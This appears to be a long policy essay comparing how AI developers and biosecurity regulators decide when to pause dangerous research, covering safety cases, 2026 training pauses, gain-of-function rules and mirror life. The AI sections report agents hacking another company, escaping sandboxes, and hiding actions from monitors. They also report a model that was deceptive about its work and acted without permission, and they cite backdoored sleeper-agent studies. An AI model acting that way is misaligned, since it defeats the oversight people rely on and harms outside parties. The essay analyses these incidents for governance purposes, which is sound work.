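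METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. One of the eight was Anthropic's, but in February 2026 the company replaced the version METR had reviewed and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows from the worry that someone less careful will do the work anyway, but it also means that the commitment lasted only until Anthropic found it too burdensome.

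A threshold determines when safeguards are due, but someone must still decide whether they are good enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

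A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't do serious harm outside the laboratory. To support this, the developer could argue that the sealed computing environment, or sandbox, will hold, that monitors will detect any attempt to get out, and that staff will stop the run in time. Records of failed escape attempts would be evidence that the sandbox will hold. But test results alone don't make a safety case, so the developer would also have to explain why those attempts were as good as anything the model might try.

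Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. They found an AI safety case that used test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly cover the decision to release a finished model, when the developer argues that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. In industries such as aerospace, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. They identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable and change the design accordingly.

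A safety case written so late can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", approval paperwork for a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues do not accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they consider the tests rigorous. But AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, and that justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods behind the record.

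OpenAI moved closer to this view on 28 September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new behaviour.

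According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines developers should keep records that agents cannot alter, and should block a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. The software that grades a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, since the model might then learn to hide its intentions. These rules address part of the criticism because they apply before a model is finished. But they cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues also warn against dividing a safety case into separate parts for each stage, because a weakness from earlier training might not show up until staff start using the model.

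### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had several chances to apply such conditions in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access. It built new tests from the failures, improved the monitoring, gave users more control and then restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for releasing models in stages. That seems fair, since few people were using the model and the failures led to better tests. The episode also showed that the tests used to approve internal access had been inadequate.

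A more serious failure followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which uses could resume. In August, it found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

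OpenAI set out its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer because it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended, but it didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Many other tasks involving Astra were to remain paused until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

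The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour, which is a long time for software. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the stricter September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

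A month after the August announcement, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that some of them escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network. It then reported that it had found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors noticing.

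A test that finds weaknesses is better evidence than one too weak to find any. But OpenAI's conclusion doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit, and repairing the known flaws doesn't show how many others remain. Outsiders had little opportunity to challenge the restart because OpenAI didn't announce it until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this.

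These failures were survivable, and OpenAI learned from them, but they were less visible. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review it began after the July attack. If OpenAI found many of these cases only by searching its records, its agents had been failing unnoticed for some time.

The clearest case of a test stopping a release came in late September, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Cancelling a finished model costs money, but OpenAI was still selling the predecessor, which was less than a month old, and hoped to train later models from the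 same base.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November it postponed the initial training of its next model, due that month, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

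The company that in February withdrew a promise to pause chose to delay nine months later. This is some evidence that pauses are sometimes possible despite competition, at least for a company near the front. But rivals and the public can rely less on an optional delay than on a commitment, because the company can end the delay whenever it decides it is satisfied.

### What makes a stage a real constraint

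A stage constrains a developer only if some result would keep the next stage from starting. That result is much easier to agree on before the test, because afterward the developer has already paid for the model, rivals may have released theirs, and a disappointing score can start to look good enough. In 2026 the companies behind the two largest postponed training projects said what kind of evidence they wanted, but neither published a score or finding that would decide whether its project could go ahead.

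At the end of November OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability that a company could exceed only after proving that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI has found gets harder as models become more capable. Perplexity takes little compute to measure during training, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

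Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety-case arguments into rigid standards, since an engineer with a new design may need a new argument for its safety. Fixing conditions in advance seems to conflict with this objection, but less so if regulators fix only what the developer has to show and what would count as failure, and let the developer choose the argument. The NIH did something similar when it let laboratories choose between more secure rooms and weaker bacteria.

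A second safeguard is to have someone other than the builder decide whether the evidence is good enough. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto it. Several vetoes add little if the managers would all make the same mistake, which is more likely when they share the same information and interest in finishing the model. OpenAI would also make safety part of the performance reviews of those in charge of a run, which would give them a personal reason to care about it. It would be better to judge how well that works a year after release than on launch day.

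OpenAI also decides on safeguards internally under the *Preparedness Framework*. Advisers recommend safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that drug companies must run trials under a government agency's rules, whereas AI companies judge their own products. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements, including standards for when development should slow or stop.

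Outside reviewers have begun to get better access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether monitors would catch them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

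Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence. Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, had the engineering firm Edge Case review its safety case. The reviewers spent three months on it and found it well structured. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora says he had no part in the review. Even an independent reviewer may only be able to publish a warning. Amodei has proposed letting authorities block releases that pose unacceptable risks, which would give a reviewer's findings much more force.

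A good condition and an independent judge don't help if the first failure is too large to survive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the work into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each advance. During the research stage, models train without live access to the internet, so a failure has fewer ways to spread. These stages limit who can reach a model, but not how capable it is. A single large training run might produce a model far more capable than any its developers have studied, and they would face all its new abilities at once.

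Asilomar's participants could limit each step by volume, and advised against growing more than ten litres of bacteria if the product might be harmful. AI developers have no such simple measure, so they are trying waiting periods. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The wait will protect only against failures that people can notice within that time.

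## How the most dangerous research areas are identified

A waiting period or a safety review protects people only from work that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. Most research is harmless, so funders and regulators need a way to pick out the few projects that aren't, preferably before they start. They can list dangerous materials, list dangerous kinds of experiment, judge what a project might lead to, or start from an irreversible event and work backwards through the steps that would make it possible.

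| Method | What it misses | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Listing materials | Organisms that are new or not yet on the list | Harmless work on a listed organism |
| Listing experiments | Dangerous results from experiments nobody thought to list | Routine studies that fit a listed description |
| Judging outcomes | Results that surprise the people doing the judging | Projects whose worst outcome is easy to imagine but very unlikely |
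| Tracing steps | Routes nobody has traced, and harm that builds up gradually | Useful work that happens to lie on the route |

How broad a rule for flagging dangerous research should be depends on what happens to the projects it flags. In an invented example, a government funds 10,000 projects on microbes, of which 20 are dangerous. A broad rule that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the safe ones flags 518 projects, of which 19 are dangerous. Reviewing the flagged projects would delay 499 safe ones, while banning them would cancel that many. A narrow rule that catches 60 per cent of the dangerous projects and 0.2 per cent of the safe ones flags only about 32 projects but misses eight dangerous ones.

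### Lists of dangerous materials

The United States has regulated "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, since the 1990s. The rules at first covered only transfers of these agents, but Congress extended them to possession after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. The list now has about 60 entries. Laboratories that hold any of these agents have to register, and their staff have to pass a security check. The advantage of a list is that inspectors can apply it by checking what a laboratory holds, without having to predict anything.

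A list can't include an organism that nobody has identified, such as the virus that causes COVID-19 before late 2019. It can also miss research that uses a mild organism but teaches people about a lethal one. In 2017 the Canadian virologist David Evans revealed that his team had reconstructed horsepox, which was not a select agent. He hoped the work would lead to a better smallpox vaccine, but critics worried that it would help someone recreate the closely related smallpox virus.

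Listing an organism also burdens the people who study how to treat the disease it causes. Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research*, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules tightened. The total number of papers rose, but the number for each million dollars of funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. Some of that fall probably came from the large increase in funding after 2001, since new laboratories take years to produce results.

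### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the result suggested that someone might do the same to a human virus. It helped persuade a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, to look at experiments as well as organisms. The Fink report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. These were experiments that would:

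- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one virulent
- make a microbe spread more easily
- change which hosts it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

The committee proposed reviewing these experiments rather than banning them. That was sensible, because the descriptions also fit a good deal of ordinary medical research. A study of how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug matches the second item, and doctors need the results to choose treatments. It is also harder to recognise an experiment's type from its plan than from its results. The mousepox team, for example, would have had to realise beforehand that its infertility project might defeat a vaccine.

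### The bird flu dispute

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. About 60 per cent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams.

H5N1 was already a select agent, and the experiments matched at least two items on the Fink report's list. Nobody had to act on the match, because the government did not yet require such reviews. The government's advisory board on biosecurity saw the work only when the teams had finished and wanted to publish. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out key details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence, it voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier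 do so. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work, which ended up lasting about a year.

Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds and prepare vaccines against it. Critics doubted that officials could check wild viruses fast enough for this to matter, and thought an accident might start the kind of pandemic the research was supposed to prevent. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014, based on past accidents in American laboratories, that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 that, given the extra protections in his own laboratory, a pandemic should happen less than once in 33 billion years.

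These estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby may well have overestimated the danger by using accident rates from less secure laboratories. Fouchier's figure has the same weakness as the tiny collider estimates, because a mistake in the calculation is far more likely than the event it describes. Regulators who wanted to judge such research by its possible outcomes therefore had no agreed estimate.

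### From organisms to outcomes

The first compulsory American policy, in March 2012, required a review only if a project involved one of 15 named microbes and toxins and could also produce one of seven effects, which closely resembled those in the Fink report. Requiring both conditions avoided flagging every study of drug resistance, but a project on an unlisted virus needed no review, however dangerous its aim.

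In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax, accidentally sent out H5N1 in a shipment of milder flu, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Although it was limited to these three viruses, it initially stopped about 20 projects, including some that few people thought dangerous, such as developing mice that could catch MERS, which researchers needed for testing treatments. The NIH later let roughly half of the projects continue, including the work on mice.

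The pause ended in December 2017 with a framework that judged projects by their expected outcomes. A special committee would review a project if researchers could reasonably anticipate that it would create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a microbe that had been made more transmissible or virulent, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in the next five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the framework for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

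Work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan shows why that phrase mattered. The NIH funded it through a nonprofit, the EcoHealth Alliance, and decided in advance that the framework did not apply because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that one altered virus had made laboratory mice sicker than the original. It called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth should have reported it at once, which EcoHealth disputed. According to the NIH, these viruses were far too different from the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. But its reviewers had failed to foresee the kind of result the framework was meant to catch.

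In 2024 the government tried to close the gaps by combining the methods. NIH explains that the new framework merged four earlier policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Its first category covered research that involved listed microbes and could have worrying effects, and the list was now much longer. Its second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whether or not they were listed. COGR, an association of research universities, says that projects in the second category also needed approval from a health department committee, and that their researchers would report twice a year instead of once.

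This framework was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) followed in June. The agency suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, describes itself as a move from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. It drops the list of microbes but still depends on a list of seven outcomes. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that most of them go back to the Fink report:

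| Outcome in the 2026 policy | Closest item in the Fink report |
|---|---|
| The agent becomes more harmful | Greater virulence |
| Immunity or vaccination against it works less well | Making a vaccine ineffective |
| It resists drugs and other protection, or evades detection | Resistance; escape from detection |
| It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse | Easier spread; in part, use as a weapon |
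| It infects different hosts or tissues | A change of hosts |
| People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it | None |
| Someone recreates an eradicated or extinct agent | None |

The wording is even closer to the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The biggest change is in the consequence of a match, which led to a review in 2012 and can now lead to a ban.

The ban covers federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project falls under it if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and is also capable of seriously harming society, such as by causing a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. A project that merely could lead to one of the outcomes, with the same possible harm, counts as "potential" dangerous research, and an agency may fund it after a review.

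The line between a ban and a review depends largely on probability. Under the policy, a project has "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't similarly explain "substantial risk", so a researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent could reasonably place the project in either class.

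Because the policy drops the list of microbes, it also depends much more on the second condition, serious harm to society. Its definition of a biological agent covers any microbe that can harm a person, an animal, a plant "or other living organism". Taken literally, this includes viruses that attack only bacteria. A team that redirected one against a drug-resistant infection would be changing the virus's host, which is the fifth outcome. The project should still be allowed, but only because someone has judged that it won't overwhelm hospitals, as nobody would expect it to.

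Researchers first judge their own work and must certify that judgement in writing. If they think a project might qualify, they analyse its risks and benefits with a panel of at least five experts at their institution. Before an agency can fund the project, a single national panel, the independent third-party review body, must review it and make a recommendation. This national review should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 in an emergency or for national security. The agency makes the final decision.

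The panel's main job is to confirm that a project does not belong in the banned class. The policy lets reviewers consider a project's value for vaccines and treatments, but the safety plan they examine must show how the researchers will avoid doing dangerous research, rather than how they will do it safely. The panel is independent of the applicants, and its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and the White House makes the final decision on the agencies' plans to carry out the policy.

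Each year the panel may audit up to a quarter of the certificates that deny any danger, to discourage researchers from calling everything harmless. If a funded project turns out to fall in the banned class, the researchers have to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy has two large gaps. First, it does not ban privately funded research. The U.S. Government says such a ban would need a new law, although universities that take federal money must report any such work on their premises. Second, the policy exempts purely computational research, even if it aims to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concerns. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent, but by then the design already exists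 and it may be too late to control every copy.

### Has it taken effect?

The ban is official policy, but the system for reviewing borderline projects was still incomplete in autumn 2026. The review body was due by 18 October. The policy gives two different deadlines for agencies to issue detailed guidance, 180 days in one place and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter one, which ended on 17 November. Until the guidance and the review body exist, projects NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused.

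On 24 November Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed those projects as paused and advised researchers to watch for guidance. Its newest entry was from 16 November, so it might not have included something issued on the last day. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own panels, and they cannot send agencies any borderline proposals until their procedures are in place. Some researchers will therefore have waited more than a year and a half to learn whether their work counts as dangerous.

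### Arguments over the policy

The U.S. government argues that some experiments are too dangerous for any likely benefit to justify. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presents the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. A ban also prevents officials from approving a risky project because of benefits that might never arrive, as they could under the earlier system.

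The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the categories are broad enough to stop research the country needs to fight infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, who would rather fund safer buildings and better training. ASM represents people whose grants are at stake, but its objection could still be right. Safer buildings do reduce accidents, though they do much less to prevent someone from misusing a published result.

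SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse researchers about what they may do. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, warns a law firm's clients about extensive new duties to review, certify, monitor and report. Because missing a danger carries a five-year penalty, many researchers will probably report anything doubtful or choose another subject.

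Wain-Hobson, who has long wanted to restrict this research, sees the grey area as a strength because no list can cover everything biologists might do. He welcomes case-by-case review of projects that only might be dangerous. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise describes the main change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

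Broad wording suits a review much better than a ban, so both sides have a point. If the review panel works quickly and agencies reserve the ban for projects with a high chance of a severe outcome, the policy may stop little worthwhile research. If agencies interpret "substantial risk" as almost any risk, the policy could end much of the routine research on drug resistance. The panel's first year of public reports should show which is happening.

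### Mirror life and the irreversible step

A footnote to the first outcome adds that it "includes creation of mirror organisms". They fit awkwardly there, because the outcome concerns making an existing agent more harmful and no mirror organism exists. Scientists found this danger by asking what would happen if a long research programme succeeded. Officials could not have found it by reviewing the risks of existing microbes.

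Many of the molecules in living things are "handed", meaning that they could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones throughout. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), the December warning in *Science*, 38 scientists reasoned about such an organism in four steps:

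1. It could feed itself, since some nutrients have no handedness.
2. It could escape much of the immune system of people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise and break down microbes largely by the shape of their molecules.
3. It could persist outdoors, because the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would be unable to attack it.
4. Nobody could remove it once it had spread through soil and water. Some drugs might still treat infected people, but nobody could treat whole forests.

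The second step has some direct support from experiments with mirror proteins, which the body digests poorly and which tend to provoke weak immune responses. The first is less certain, because an organism that could use only part of the available food might grow too slowly to cause an epidemic. The 38 scientists did not claim to know that such an organism would spread, but they thought the danger was plausible and severe enough that nobody should make one to find out.

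Scientists concerned about mirror bacteria expected that building one would take at least another decade and a large investment, which gives researchers time to examine the steps in between. The mirror molecules that drug developers want cannot reproduce, so a laboratory accident with them would end when the supply ran out. The scientists therefore did not ask for limits on research into these molecules, but they asked funders not to support work whose goal is a mirror organism.

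Only compelling evidence of safety would reverse this advice. Researchers could gather some of it without making an organism, for instance by testing whether immune cells respond to mirror molecules after all. A strong response would undermine the second step. Evidence about how a mirror bacterium would behave in soil is harder to get safely. The scientists did not accept built-in safeguards as a substitute for such evidence, because someone else could make a mirror bacterium without them.

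If RAND's researchers are right that regulators can't tighten the rules for mirror life gradually, a rule has to be in place before anyone takes the step it forbids. RAND has also written an introduction to mirror life for policymakers, to give them a shared set of facts before they debate the rules.

### Where on the route to stop

The hardest case is a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in every cell, and a mirror version could produce large mirror proteins that chemists struggle to make in other ways. It would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. A policy based on outcomes is unlikely to cover a mirror ribosome because it does not infect anyone, and the American footnote mentions only the finished organism. Somebody who traces the steps toward a mirror cell will notice the ribosome, but must then decide whether to give up the drugs that could be made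 with it.

Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in Hangzhou whose team builds mirror versions of the cell's machinery, opposes stopping such work. In *Mirror of the unknown* (2025), he argues that a mirror organism is still very distant and that research on mirror molecules has value of its own. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared restrictions to banning the transistor because it would lead to cybercrime decades later. Zhu has more to lose from a ban than most people, but he also has a better understanding of how far the field has to go.

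The comparison with the transistor is weak in one respect, because cybercrime arrived gradually and people could respond to it while they went on using computers. It is more useful as a warning about how much earlier research a restriction might cover. If every advance that makes mirror life easier to create counts as a step towards it, the restriction could cover much of synthetic chemistry. A regulator can limit this by restricting only steps that bring the organism much closer and have few other uses. Mirror genomes seem to meet that test better than mirror drugs do, and mirror ribosomes fall in between.

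### Do pathogens and mirror life deserve different verdicts?

Many biologists accept a ban on mirror organisms but defend at least some gain-of-function research. To judge whether these positions are consistent, it helps to ask whether anyone could stop the organism if it escaped, whether the expected benefit requires making it, and whether nature might produce it anyway.

Three considerations favour a ban on creating mirror bacteria. Nobody knows how to stop one, mirror molecules could supply most of the benefits, and ordinary life has no known way to evolve into its mirror image. For an enhanced flu virus, the same considerations are mixed. Vaccines and immunity eventually bring flu pandemics under control, though the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people first. Safer experiments may provide some of the same information. The best reason to treat the two fields differently is that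 nature might well produce a bird flu that spreads between people, so the world faces that danger even if every laboratory stops.

Someone who favours tighter rules on pathogens can still say that biologists apply a double standard if they act on a plausible mechanism for mirror life but demand proof of harm for pathogens. The case against mirror life is theoretical, whereas laboratory escapes have happened. The flu that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from the 1950s, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The critic can also point out that hardly any working scientists would lose a grant because of a ban on mirror organisms.

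The two dangers differ in size as well as in likelihood, so it is consistent to restrict both kinds of research to different degrees. A mirror bacterium might do permanent damage everywhere, so weaker evidence is enough to justify a ban. A laboratory pandemic would probably end, but it is more likely to happen in the next ten years. That supports strict rules for the small group of experiments aimed at making a human virus spread more easily, but gives much less support to a ban on all research that matches one of seven outcomes.

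Tracing steps would also help pathogen policy. Publication is irreversible because nobody can recall instructions once other people have copied them. In 2012 the advisory board had to consider publication after the work was already finished. The 2026 policy asks researchers to plan beforehand for the disclosure of sensitive results. It also suggests that journals review such papers more strictly, but doesn't require them to.

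### Asking experts what is coming

All four methods need someone to think of the danger first. Horizon scanning is meant to make this depend less on luck. Many experts suggest issues, score them, discuss them and then score them again in private. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues used a group of 38 people to choose 20 emerging issues, ranging from crops for a changing climate to the malicious use of chemicals that affect the brain.

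Mirror life was not among the 20, although biologists had discussed it for years. This omission doesn't discredit the exercise, because the short list was never meant to cover every danger, but averaging scores makes such omissions more likely. If nine experts give a danger 10 points out of 100 and the one specialist who understands it gives it 95, the average is 18.5. An issue that everyone scores at 30 will rank higher. Organisers can reduce this problem by also looking at the issues experts disagree on most and asking the specialist to explain the high score.

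The scan's results are now mainly of historical interest. Its method is still useful for suggesting which research programmes to examine more closely, but the mirror life warning came from a group that spent months on a single question.

### Does AI have an equivalent?

AI has rough counterparts to the first and third methods. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Like a list of microbes, this is easy to check, but it misses a smaller model that is dangerous because it was trained better, and it catches a large one that does nothing dangerous. Developers' capability thresholds correspond to the third method, judging outcomes.

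Both classify a model, usually one that already exists or is in training, so neither helps much in judging whether a line of research is dangerous. A new training method could make every later model harder to control without pushing any single model over a threshold. The equivalent in biology would be to inspect each finished microbe without considering what the research could lead to.

There is no generally accepted list of dangerous AI experiments. The closest match to gain-of-function research is work that deliberately gives a model a bad property to study it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until they saw a trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A rule against creating deceptive models would have prevented this useful result. The models were too weak to do much harm, so a sensible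 list would have to consider the model's capabilities as well as the kind of experiment, much as the 2012 policy considered both the microbe and the experiment's effects.

A few AI researchers have begun to identify risky research directions before anyone has built the dangerous system, as scientists did when they warned about mirror life. Many current models work through a problem in text that people can read, which gives developers a chance to notice bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that models designed to reason in numbers instead of words could remove this chance. It asks developers to weigh that loss when they choose how to build and train a model.

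Letting AI systems do most of the research on their successors is another candidate for the most dangerous research, since people might lose the ability to follow or halt it. But developers automate research a little at a time, and each step has immediate uses in ordinary programming. Mirror life research has a recognisable last step, making a cell that can reproduce, but researchers don't agree on which step in AI would be the last one they could undo. They may be able to identify it only after taking it.

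## Ordering a research agenda by its value for safety

A funder who knows which research is dangerous still has to decide which safety problems to pay for first. There are usually more of them than anyone can afford, and some of the most important look almost hopeless. One way to compare them is to estimate how far each project would lower the chance of a catastrophe:

score = (risk removed by a solution × chance that the extra work finds it in time) − harm from capability spillover.

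The last term covers safety work that also makes the technology more powerful. If a project only answers a question, how much risk it removes depends on the answer's value of information.

Suppose that solving area A would remove 10 percentage points of risk, that extra work has a 5 per cent chance of solving it, and that spillover from the work adds 0.4 points of risk. A scores (10 × 0.05) − 0.4 = 0.1. Solving area B would remove only 2 points, but extra work has a 20 per cent chance of solving it and no spillover, so B scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The same money would therefore reduce expected risk four times as much in B as in A, even though A is the bigger problem.

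B ranks above A because of the added risk from spillover. That risk could come from work that brings a dangerous system forward by two months, if each lost month of preparation adds 0.2 points of risk. The rule subtracts the full amount because researchers can speed up a technology without solving the problem they set out to solve. If they could reduce the added risk below 0.1 points, for instance by keeping some results private, A would rank above B.

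The scores are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. If A's chance is 10 per cent, A scores 0.6 and beats B, but if it is 2 per cent, the work does more harm than good. Hardly anyone can tell those two chances apart, so the rule is more useful for showing which guess a choice depends on than for producing a final ranking.

### Neglect and dependencies

The chance in the rule is the amount by which extra work raises the chance of a solution. Suppose each research team has an independent 5 per cent chance of solving a problem. The first team adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a solution, but the thirty-first adds only about 1, because there is already a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the other thirty will succeed. A neglected problem therefore tends to score better than a crowded one of the same size. But a field may be empty because good researchers tried it and gave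 up, so a funder should find out whether that happened before treating neglect as an opportunity.

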